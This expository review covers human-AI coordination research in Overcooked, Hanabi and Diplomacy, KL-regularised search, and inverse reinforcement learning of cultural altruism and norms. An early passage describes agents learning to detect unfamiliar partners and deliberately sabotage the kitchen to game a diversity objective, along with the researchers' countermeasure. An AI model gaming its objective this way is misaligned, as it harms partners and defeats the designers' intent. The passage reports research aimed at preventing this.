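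Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, judge a new convention by how badly it combines with earlier ones. Their program searches for a pair of policies that score well together but poorly when one of them plays with a policy from an earlier pair. Suppose a new pair scores 100 together. The new convention adds almost nothing to the collection if its members still score 95 with the most compatible earlier partner, but it adds a lot if they score 20.

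This objective rewards an agent for failing with outsiders, so the agent can learn to recognise them and ruin the game on purpose. For example, it might put a plate in an odd place at the start. If its partner picks the plate up, they cook as usual, and if not, the agent sabotages the kitchen. The two conventions then look incompatible, even if the cooking is identical.

To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues start some games with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing, then switch to ordinary cooperation within the new pair at an unannounced moment. After the switch, the agent earns points only by cooperating, so the plate is no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will earn points. They report that an agent trained on the resulting collection did significantly better with human partners in Overcooked than agents trained by plain self-play or with the simpler measure of diversity,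 and exceeded human-level performance.

People may do something that none of an agent's artificial training partners did, however those partners were produced. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that was trained without human data and played successfully with people. It also acknowledges that the agent can truly generalise only to teammates who behave like its training partners. The researchers also had to slow the agent down, because the game ran at ten steps a second and people took only three or four actions a second.

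### New people in a new kitchen

An agent that works well with a stranger in a familiar kitchen has shown transfer to a new person, but it may still fail if the onions are moved. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and say that almost all of them vary only the partner. Recent work has improved these tests in other ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures collisions per delivery as well as points, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of three.

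Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first in a very simple game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Ordinary self-play produces private habits such as "red goes up, blue goes down." Jha and colleagues instead changed the squares' locations and the agents' starting positions before every game. The resulting agent scored 0.931 with an unfamiliar partner on an arrangement it had not seen in training, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

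Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens, and trained an agent by self-play across them. They compared it with agents that had practised in a single kitchen. On 100 new kitchens, the single-kitchen agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. So did agents trained by E3T, a method that adds randomness to the practice partner's moves and learns to predict them. Jha and colleagues think such agents learn sequences like "go to the third cell and interact" instead of learning that onions belong in pots.

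Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. The agent with varied training had never practised in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had practised there. E3T, which had also practised there, scored higher than both. But people rated the agent with varied training as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Keeping out of a person's way can lower the score, particularly if the person is playing badly.

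The generator for the new kitchens takes its walls from the five standard kitchens, then moves the pots, onions, plates and delivery points around and rotates the result. Training therefore included the wall plans of the kitchens in the human test, but not those exact kitchens. Jha and colleagues also found that further practice in one kitchen made the agent better there and worse in the 100 others.

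Zhang and colleagues found that varied layouts don't always prevent private conventions. Their foraging game has two goals, and the two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which varies both.

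The method trains several self-play agents in many kitchens, saves copies of them at different stages of training, and then trains a new agent with all of these copies, again in many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict how the kitchen will look a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered its scores. The researchers could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimate improved as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot when it had a skilled partner, but with a beginner it used another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be cooked.

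In games with 73 people, this agent scored significantly higher than all five agents it was compared with, including Jha's and Sarkar's. E3T was not among the five, although it had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent in games with people. The agent's practice partners were about as varied, by a standard measure, as those in Fictitious Co-Play (0.299 compared with 0.309), so unusually varied partners can't explain the result.

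| | People | Had the new agent practised in the test kitchens? | Main result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carroll and colleagues** | 60 | Yes | Better than self-play |
| **Strouse and colleagues** | 114 | Yes | Better than practice with one human clone |
| **Jha and colleagues** | 80 | No | Better than Fictitious Co-Play, worse than E3T |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | 73 | No | Better than Fictitious Co-Play and varied layouts alone |

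The choice of practice kitchens matters too. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared choosing kitchens by the score the agent earned with choosing them by its regret, an estimate of how far it fell short of the best possible score. Choosing by score led to better play with a human clone in all five test kitchens.

### How much convention is there in Overcooked?

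Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, added to an agent's training the kinds of situations that an unknown partner might create. They conclude that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked largely because they have never met those situations, an explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. They also conclude that the original game is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. Their explanation fits the large benefit that Strouse and colleagues got from badly trained partners. The new version of the game adds chance events and gives the players different information. In that version, training on a wide range of situations is not enough for agents to coordinate well.

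*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchens also use one fixed recipe, so an agent only has to work out where its partner is going. In a harder kitchen with tomatoes and three recipes, cooks on opposite sides can't see each other. The agent has to infer the partner's recipe from what is in the pot and which ingredients the partner collects.

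Demonstrations probably matter more when there are many possible conventions. The ring has two directions of travel, and 32 separate training runs are very likely to produce both if each is reasonably common. But Lerer and Peysakhovich's game with a speaker and a listener had 6,840 possible codes, so 32 runs could cover less than half of one percent of them. An agent might still learn to work out an unfamiliar code as it plays, but it would take time and make mistakes. It could learn the code much faster from a few recordings of people using it. Hanabi's hints and some of the signals in Diplomacy are closer to this second case.

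### Search that stays close to human play

In these harder games, a clone learns some human conventions but also human mistakes. A program that searches ahead for the best move can avoid those mistakes, but may choose moves that its partners don't understand. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined cloning with search in a family of methods known as piKL.

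Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and Q(a) the average score that the search expects after it. The program chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if π and τ are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from human play.

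The same steps as in maximum entropy IRL lead to the same exponential formula, but with the human probabilities as a starting point:

π(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, but the search finds that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. So τ = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0, 1). At λ = 0.5, the second action's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, compared with 0.9 for the first, which gives it a probability of about 45%. Other values of λ give:

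| λ | First action (the human favourite) | Second action (the higher score) |
|---|---|---|
| **Very large** | 90% | 10% |
| **1** | 77% | 23% |
| **0.5** | 55% | 45% |
| **0.2** | 6% | 94% |
| **0.1** | 0.04% | 99.96% |

If two actions have the same value, the program chooses them as often as people do. If the clone gives an action a probability of zero, the program never takes it, even if it looks good. This rules out moves that would confuse a partner, but also any excellent moves that no human has found.

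The formula doesn't specify where Q comes from, and for conventions this is crucial. In the corridor where people step right 80% of the time, suppose a smooth pass scores 1. If the search assumes that the other person also steps right 80% of the time, stepping right is worth 0.8 and stepping left 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the program then steps right 93% of the time, following the local convention more consistently than people there do. If the search instead assumes a partner who has learned in self-play to keep left, stepping left is worth 1 and stepping right 0, and the program steps left 65% of the time despite the penalty. The program therefore needs a realistic prediction of its partner as well as an anchor for its own moves.

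### Self-play and human habits in Diplomacy

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained the first successful neural network for no-press Diplomacy to imitate play from more than 150,000 human games. They also used it as the starting point for a second agent, which trained further by self-play. Both agents beat the popular rule-based programs of the time.

A later agent, DORA, learned without human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes it as superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the full seven-player game, it played poorly with agents other than itself. The two versions share most of their rules, which suggests that DORA struggled more with the other players' habits than with the game's mechanics.

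*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) looked at how this happens during training by placing one agent among six copies of a more human-like agent and measuring its score at different stages of self-play. Stopping self-play early generally helped against these opponents. So did freezing the network that proposes moves to consider during self-play, and using an updated version only in the test games. When the network changed during self-play, training drifted too easily towards strategies that didn't fit with human ones. An agent can therefore depart from human conventions because of which moves the network proposes, since it can't choose or expect any others.

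Jacob and colleagues applied their penalty to a method that searches for an equilibrium among all seven players. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, the result predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, while playing substantially better. A little search can make a model of people more accurate as well as stronger because human players also think ahead, and a network that has only learned which moves tend to follow which positions probably misses some of what they see.

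### Hanabi with strangers and experts

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same idea to playing Hanabi with people, using a human-regularised search method called piKL3. The researchers compared it with BR-BC, an agent trained, much like Carroll and colleagues' agent in Overcooked, to respond as well as possible to a clone of human players. They also compared both agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

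Each of them played with a wide range of strangers. Everyone had a random username, and the agents waited longer when the choice of move was less clear, so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall.

The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead with other experts. The groups were small and the standard errors large, so these differences are only a trend. The two-player game also isn't especially popular among advanced players, many of whom prefer partners they know and can discuss strategy with after each game, so an expert may have excellent conventions for playing with friends but still be unsure what a stranger's hint means.

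BR-BC also outscored the experts, so the comparison with them doesn't show that human-regularised search was necessary. Practising with a human clone was enough to do well with a mixed group of strangers. The researchers had expected the search to help more with experts, because piKL3 can model stronger players and should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

### A shared test and language models

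Human studies like these are expensive and hard to repeat with the same people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on a large collection of games. They keep the stand-ins on their own server, so that other researchers can test agents with them but can't study them in detail. They released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that learn from few demonstrations. The challenge covers two- and three-player games.

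Every agent in the challenge meets the same partners, so results are easy to compare. But the partners are models standing in for people, and the comparison is only as reliable as their resemblance to real players. In Overcooked, real people narrowed the differences between agents, probably by adapting to them. A fixed model of a person can't be expected to do the same unless its training games include that kind of adaptation.

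*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi games with two to five players. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each got when playing with copies of itself. Agents trained by self-play don't usually behave like this, since two strong agents with incompatible conventions can score lower together than either does with copies of itself.

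The models may have learned similar conventions from human writing about Hanabi, or they may rely mostly on the literal content of the hints, which would leave little convention to disagree about. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* also released Hanabi data for further training, and reports that a model trained on the data improved at other cooperative tasks and at following instructions. This is a form of transfer to a new task, but the Hanabi partners were all language models. Games with people who use an unusual hint convention would show more directly whether a model can learn what a partner's hints mean, particularly if the researchers varied how many hints the model saw first.

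## Altruism learned from one game and applied to another

The two cooks in standard Overcooked share one score, so neither loses anything by helping. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the game so that players lose points by helping. They recorded how often people from two cultural groups helped anyway, and trained an agent on each group's games. They report that the agents learned each group's typical level of altruism and carried it over to a different task involving money. The reported transfer is to a new task, which is where all three methods failed at the doorway in the corridor example.

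*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an early version of the work, argued that a universal moral code for AI may be impossible to construct because cultures define morality differently. Oliveira and colleagues want machines to learn local values as a child does, by watching the people around them.

### A short walk and a long one

In the modified game, each cook has half of the kitchen, with a separate stove and onion store, and is scored separately. The left-hand cook's onions are close to the stove, while the right-hand cook has to walk a long way to get onions. The left-hand cook can save the other a trip by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but loses time doing so. Each soup earns 10 points for the cook who delivers it, and a round lasts 60 seconds.

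Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino group to share more, because earlier research describes US Latinos as more collectivist on average. Everyone played three rounds without knowing that the other cook was a bot.

In Round 1, participants had the easier left side, and the bot called for help each time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, respectively). The reported statistics imply that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

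The players then changed sides. In Round 2, the bot gave onions to half of the participants and none to the rest. When everyone returned to the left side for Round 3, those who had received help shared about twice as much as in Round 1, while the others hardly changed. One minute with a generous bot therefore affected sharing more than group membership did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1.

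The effect of Round 2 suggests that many people share only if others do, which is closer to Bicchieri's account of norms than to a fixed taste for giving. The agents could not have learned this condition, because they learned only from Round 1 and their reward functions have no input for whether the other cook has helped before.

### From onions to a reward function

The training data are short recordings, called traces, that start when a participant picks up an onion and end when the participant puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. They made four datasets: all traces from Latino participants, all traces from White participants, traces that ended in sharing, and traces that didn't. They used the last two to train a fully altruistic agent and a non-altruistic one for comparison.

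These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages for Round 1. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups at three onions each, so the 476 shared onions come to at least 0.58 per soup, about three times the average across both groups. Perhaps the averages exclude participants who shared onions but never finished a soup, or some participants put the same onion on the bridge more than once.

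The reward depends on 18 numbers that describe the state of the game:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| **Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove** | 6 |
| **Direction the agent is facing** | 4 |
| **Place on the shortest path to its own stove, with an onion in hand** | 4 |
| **Whether there is an onion on the bridge** | 1 |
| **Onions in the pot** | 1 |
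| **Whether the agent has an onion** | 1 |
| **Whether the other agent has an onion** | 1 |

Oliveira and colleagues chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on the training results. A neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units turns the 18 numbers into a single reward.

Training uses Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. In each round, PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a policy to maximize the network's current reward. The program then compares how often this policy and the human participants visited each state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

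For example, suppose 16% of the human traces end at the bridge but only 5% of the policy's do. The program raises the reward for states like that one, and the next policy will probably share more. A smaller percentage of the White group's traces end at the bridge, so training on them should stop at a lower reward for sharing.

Both trained networks assigned a high value to having onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The one trained on Latino participants assigned more value than the other network to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion. Oliveira and colleagues see the ability to inspect these values as an advantage over large language models, because a designer can check a few named features while the system learns or after something goes wrong. Their argument is reasonable, but a single value per feature is a simplification, because the effect of one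 feature in a neural network can depend on the others.

### The sharing ratio and six new kitchens

To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues took human traces of sharing and of cooking and scored them with each learned reward function. They rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged them over the steps of each trace. The *sharing ratio* is

average reward on sharing traces / average reward on cooking traces.

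The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino participants, on White participants and on no sharing. This order matches the human data.

But the ratio compares rewards, so it is a poor measure of how many onions an agent gives away. Suppose cooking yields an average reward of 1.0 per step under both reward functions, while sharing yields 0.5 under one and 0.7 under the other. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.7, but if the two kinds of trip take equally long, an agent that always chooses the higher-reward trip will cook every time in both cases. An agent that sometimes takes the second-best option would share more often with the higher ratio, but how much more would depend on the original size of the rewards, which the rescaling removes.

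The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions when it played. The published evidence for this is thin. The supplement shows one trip by each agent, in which the Latino-trained agent shares its onion and the White-trained agent cooks with its own, but the comparison between agents is based on the ratio.

The first transfer test used six new kitchen layouts, with no further training. Oliveira and colleagues moved the players, the onion stores and the counters to change how much effort sharing took. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

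This is a mild form of transfer to a new layout. The same two reward functions score the same features in each kitchen, and one of them always assigns more value to an onion on the bridge, so it would have been surprising if the order had reversed. The human participants played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows how much either group would have shared when sharing took more effort than cooking.

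### Keep or donate

The second test used money instead of onions. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. At every step, each must pay 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer one receives 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

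A reward function for onions and stoves cannot score this task directly. Oliveira and colleagues matched two features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Each new feature is 1 if that agent's balance is above zero and 0 otherwise. The only things carried over from the kitchen were the values of these two features, so each cultural group contributed two numbers:

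| Agent | Value of the other having money | Value of having money itself | Reward per step when both have money | Reward per step when the other has run out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-altruistic** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **White** | 0.08 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| **Latino** | 0.27 | 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| **Fully altruistic** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's own balance reached zero. An agent that runs out of money is therefore 2 points worse off, because it takes the penalty and no longer earns 1 point. The researchers then trained a policy for each agent over 100,000 practice episodes using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

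A rough calculation shows how these values affect donations. Suppose a donated unit keeps the other agent from going broke for one more step. The donor gains 0.27 if it was trained on the Latino data and 0.08 if it was trained on the White data. Suppose there is also a probability p that the donor will later need that unit and be broke for one step, which loses it 2. Donating is then worthwhile if p is below 0.27/2 = 13.5% for the Latino-trained agent and below 0.08/2 = 4% for the White-trained one. The fully altruistic agent would accept a risk of up to 50%.

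Donating is often a substantial risk because the donor's expenses average 1.2 units per step and its salary only about 1.25, so it has little to spare except after a good payday. This fits the finding that agents donated more when their own balance was high and the other's had run out. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, including when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes or changed the odds of the larger expense.

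However, the outcome was close to certain once the researchers had chosen the mapping. Let A be the average total that an agent earns from its own balance, including penalties, and B the average number of steps in which the other agent has money. Each agent maximises A + wB, where w is 0.08 or 0.27. If the best policy for the White value produces A₁ and B₁, and the best policy for the Latino value produces A₂ and B₂, then

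A₁ + 0.08B₁ ≥ A₂ + 0.08B₂

A₂ + 0.27B₂ ≥ A₁ + 0.27B₁

because neither agent can do better by using the other's policy. Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19B₂ ≥ 0.19B₁. The agent with the larger weight must keep the other in funds for at least as long, whatever the salaries and expenses are. Unless Q-learning had failed to find good policies, the donation task could not have shown the White-trained agent to be the more helpful one by this measure.

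The size of the difference depends on choices unrelated to the participants. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the acceptable risks would fall to about 2.5% and 0.7%, and both agents might keep nearly everything. The mapping is also open to question. The cook has already used an onion that is in the pot, so "agent has onion" looks like a more natural match for "I have the resource". The new task did not use the value of an onion on the bridge, which describes the act of giving most directly.

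Oliveira and colleagues say that they made the match by hand, that hand-made features can introduce bias, and that a future system should learn general features from many tasks. They describe the test as an illustration of what is possible under these assumptions. The university's announcement is less careful and states that the AI "was able to apply that value to a novel scenario".

### Would copying have done as well?

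Oliveira and colleagues accept that supervised copying could also have produced an agent for each group that matched the group's average behaviour. They argue for learning rewards because a reward function attaches values to features, so it can guide an agent wherever those features recur, perhaps in a more abstract form. A cloned policy only gives moves for a cook, such as turning towards the bridge, and the donation task has no bridge.

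The comparison is slightly unfair to copying, because people helped transfer the reward function to the new game. They could also transfer a number from the cloned policies by hand, for instance by setting the "Latino" clone to donate at a rate of 24% and the "White" clone at 14%, in line with the onions shared per soup. The "Latino" clone would then donate more, as in the reward-based approach. But each clone would give the same amount at both balances, while the reward-based agents adjusted to each balance without being told to. This flexibility is an advantage of learning a reward, provided the reward is right.

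### Who was in each group

The two groups differed in more than ethnicity:

| | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| **Men** | 48.2% | 22.1% |
| **Left-leaning** | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| **Centrist** | 20.9% | 41.1% |
| **Right-leaning** | 24.5% | 16.3% |

Men shared more than women in Round 1, and the Latino group had a larger proportion of men, so gender could explain part of the difference between the cultural groups. The supplement gives the gender difference as about 10%, but also as twice the difference between the groups. If "10%" means 0.10 onions per soup, the larger proportion of men would explain about a quarter of the 0.10 difference between the groups (0.26 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03). If the gender difference was twice the original group difference, or 0.20, it would explain about half. Oliveira and colleagues report that, after they controlled for age, gender and politics,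 the Latino group still shared significantly more.

That adjustment applies only to the comparison between people. The agents learned from every trace in their group, with no correction for the players' gender. The value of 0.27 may therefore partly reflect the number of men in the sample, and an agent trained on a Latino group with as many women as the White group might have learned a lower value.

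Politics had a less certain effect. Among people who had received help in Round 2, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than centrists did. According to the supplement, a reliable test would need an estimated 205 people in each political group, but there were only 58 on the right.

Every participant received a flat $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they delivered, so those who gave away an onion lost points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and suggest paying participants for each soup they deliver. Moving from a game with nothing at stake to a decision about savings is a big step, even if the savings are simulated.

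They also list as limitations the small number of groups, the single behaviour, and the clear choice between giving and not giving, which real situations often lack. They measured only what people did, not what people believed or intended. Without data on people's beliefs about what others do and expect, the study cannot show whether either group has a norm of sharing in Bicchieri's sense.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that a machine that learns what is typical of a group will also learn the group's typical prejudices. They suggest filtering both what the machine learns from and what it does. They also warn that someone could use an agent that imitates a person's culture to gain that person's trust.

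### Several reasons to give away an onion

Even a perfectly balanced sample would leave open *why* people shared. In the kitchen, the bot always had the longer walk, and it kept asking for help. A participant might have liked the other cook to have onions, wanted to even out an unfair game, or simply responded to the requests. (Oliveira and colleagues mention that the game involves fairness as well as altruism.) These motives lead to the same action in the kitchen and to different ones elsewhere:

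| Motive for sharing | Poorer partner who asks | Poorer partner who doesn't ask | Richer partner who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liking the partner to have something** | Share | Share | Share |
| **Evening things out** | Share | Share | Keep |
| **Answering a request** | Share | Keep | Share |

The first column describes the kitchen, and the second describes the donation task, which has no calls for help. If people shared mostly because the bot asked, the agents should have donated much less. The researchers effectively chose the first motive when they mapped "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource".

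The traces contain little evidence about that feature. Each one ends when the participant puts the onion down, so the bot can collect a shared onion only after the trace is over. If the bot was holding an onion during a trace, it had fetched one itself or received one earlier. The participant's choices within the trace had little effect on whether the bot held an onion, so it is hard to infer from them how much the participant valued the bot having one.

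This is the same problem as with the clearance and wall rewards in the corridor, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in 2000. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Someone who can choose *a*, *b* or *c* always chooses *a*. Any reward that ranks *a* highest fits this behavior, so the observations don't show whether the person prefers *b* to *c*. That preference only matters when *a* is unavailable.

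*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Suppose a reward function gives a cook 5 extra points for stepping onto a certain square and deducts 5 for leaving it. On any trip that starts and ends elsewhere, the two amounts cancel, so the best route stays the same. Footage of the kitchen therefore fits the reward function equally well with or without these adjustments.

Suppose someone puts a counter on that square. Pressing "forward" in front of it no longer moves the cook, but the learned reward still gives 5 points for pressing it. An agent that maximises this reward would stand at the counter pressing "forward" for the whole round. More footage of the original kitchen would never reveal the error, but a few seconds of footage of someone in the new kitchen would, because that person would not keep trying to walk through the counter.

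States that nobody can reach also make the learned reward ambiguous. If a wall closes off part of a room, the learned reward can have any value behind it, and the error appears only when the wall is removed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) trace the ambiguity in their setting to shaping and unreachable states.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

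The standard remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because effectively the same reward can be written in different ways. Experimental ambiguity comes from watching the person in too few environments, and a learner can remove it by choosing new ones. If the learner can choose any environment, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds only a few environments.

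*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that demonstrations from experts in different environments can sometimes identify the reward completely, apart from a constant added everywhere. But it also proves that no number of experts is enough if the situation includes exogenous variables, which change regardless of what anyone does. For example, rewarding a cook for rain outside would never affect the cooking, so no demonstration could rule out that reward. The paper also describes conditions under which an incomplete reward still produces the best behaviour in a new environment.

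Villin and colleagues studied how to choose the environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In their method, the learner first asks the expert for a demonstration under each of the available *dynamics* (the ways actions lead to new states). It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which a demonstration should reveal the most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter under the other dynamics.

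The remaining error under new dynamics provably has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics can reveal, and extra demonstrations under the same dynamics don't reduce it.

In one experiment, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues then tested it under 1,000 new dynamics and recorded the worst shortfall from the best possible result, in hundredths of a point. The ten available training environments were either all about equally different from one another, or an uneven mixture of similar and unusual ones:

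| Method | Evenly varied set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloning, one environment** | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| **IRL, one environment** | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| **IRL, ten environments in rotation** | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| **IRL, environments chosen for information** | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, IRL did slightly worse than cloning. The usual argument for learning rewards, which Oliveira and colleagues also make, held in this experiment only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. IRL with ten environments in rotation barely beat cloning when many of them were alike. The last row is for a version that chose environments by how informative they would be from the start, which worked better than beginning with a full rotation.

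In a second experiment, the expert moved through mazes towards one of three goals. The learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes whose goals were blocked. There, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

All of Oliveira and colleagues' demonstrations came from one kitchen layout. Their six other layouts would probably have been more useful for training than for testing, because they vary how much effort sharing takes. If people keep sharing when it takes twice as many steps, they must value it highly. A bot that never asked for help would show whether people help out of kindness or because they were asked, and a bot with the easier side of the kitchen would show whether they are being kind or just fair.

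Villin and colleagues make strong assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows. The expert is optimal, apart from a known amount of randomness, and has the same reward in every environment. Their proofs allow for some error by the expert, but the result is then less accurate. All their experts were simulated, so the reward was constant by design. For human experts, the main question is whether the reward stays the same across environments.

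### Learning what a value means

A program could not learn from any set of kitchens that onions correspond to money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues address part of this problem by splitting the learning into two stages. The program first learns what a value such as sustainability means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each person gives to each value.

In the first stage, people compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one is than the other with respect to a single value. Rankings alone would not be enough, because the weights in the second stage depend on the size of the differences. If two drives score −1.8 and −2.1 for efficiency, the rating is exp(−1.8) / (exp(−1.8) + exp(−2.1)) ≈ 0.57, slightly in favour of the first. The program adjusts its reward for efficiency until the reward reproduces such ratings. In theory, if this reward is a weighted sum of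 known features, one more sequence than there are features is enough, provided the sequences are well chosen.

The second stage uses maximum entropy IRL to find each person's weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice between two routes:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double | Total if efficiency counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **City centre** | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
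| **Highway** | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability still takes the less efficient highway, because it is much better for sustainability. The driver would switch routes if efficiency mattered about 2.7 times as much. Seeing the driver take the highway once therefore shows only that the ratio is below about 2.7. Observing choices between routes with other trade-offs would narrow the range further.

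This approach could replace the hand-made match between onions and money. People could rate the generosity of different rounds of Overcooked and, separately, of different episodes of the donation task. The program would learn a reward for generosity in each task, and only the weight on generosity would have to carry over.

The method has been tried only on simulated firefighters and drivers. It also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge can fail. For example, fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The assumption is particularly doubtful across cultures, which may disagree about what counts as generous as well as how much generosity matters.

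Oliveira and colleagues cite a case that is difficult for any method of this kind. In the Trust Game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives more than was sent and decides how much to return. The anthropologist Lee Cronk found that Maasai men in East Africa played differently when the game was presented in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A reward function based only on how much money each player holds would not predict this difference. It would also need a feature for what kind of gift the players think they are making.

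Oliveira and colleagues conclude from this example that one narrow task may not capture a culture's values, and that training should cover many tasks and settings. They also propose testing their result directly by having Latino and White participants play the donation game. They write that the AI is culturally misaligned if people's donations don't match the agents' predictions.

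## Inferring a community's rules from compliance and violation

In the corridor example, all three methods failed at the doorway where five people were waiting. The rule there is that whoever arrived first goes first. This simple rule is hard to express as a reward for being in a certain place, because a snapshot of five people near a door doesn't show who arrived first. Some researchers therefore write programs that infer explicit rules.

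### Writing a norm in logic

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give three reasons to represent norms as logical statements instead of rewards. First, norms can depend on history. An ordinary reward function scores only the current situation, so at a shop's exit it gives the same score to a customer who has paid and one who hasn't. A designer can add "has paid" to the description of the situation, but only after realising that payment matters. Second, logical statements are easier for people to read and check. Third, they can apply in a new environment if it shares the same basic concepts. "Pay before you leave" still works in a shop with a different floor plan if the program can recognise paying and leaving there.

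Kasenberg and Scheutz use linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary true-or-false statements. G means "always", F "at some point", X "at the next step" and U "until", while ¬ means "not". The shop's rule becomes

¬leave U paid

or, in plain words, "the customer does not leave until she has paid". Strictly, U also requires her to pay eventually, so a customer who looks around and buys nothing breaks the rule. That is a mistake in the rule, and it is far easier to find in one line of logic than in the weights of a neural network.

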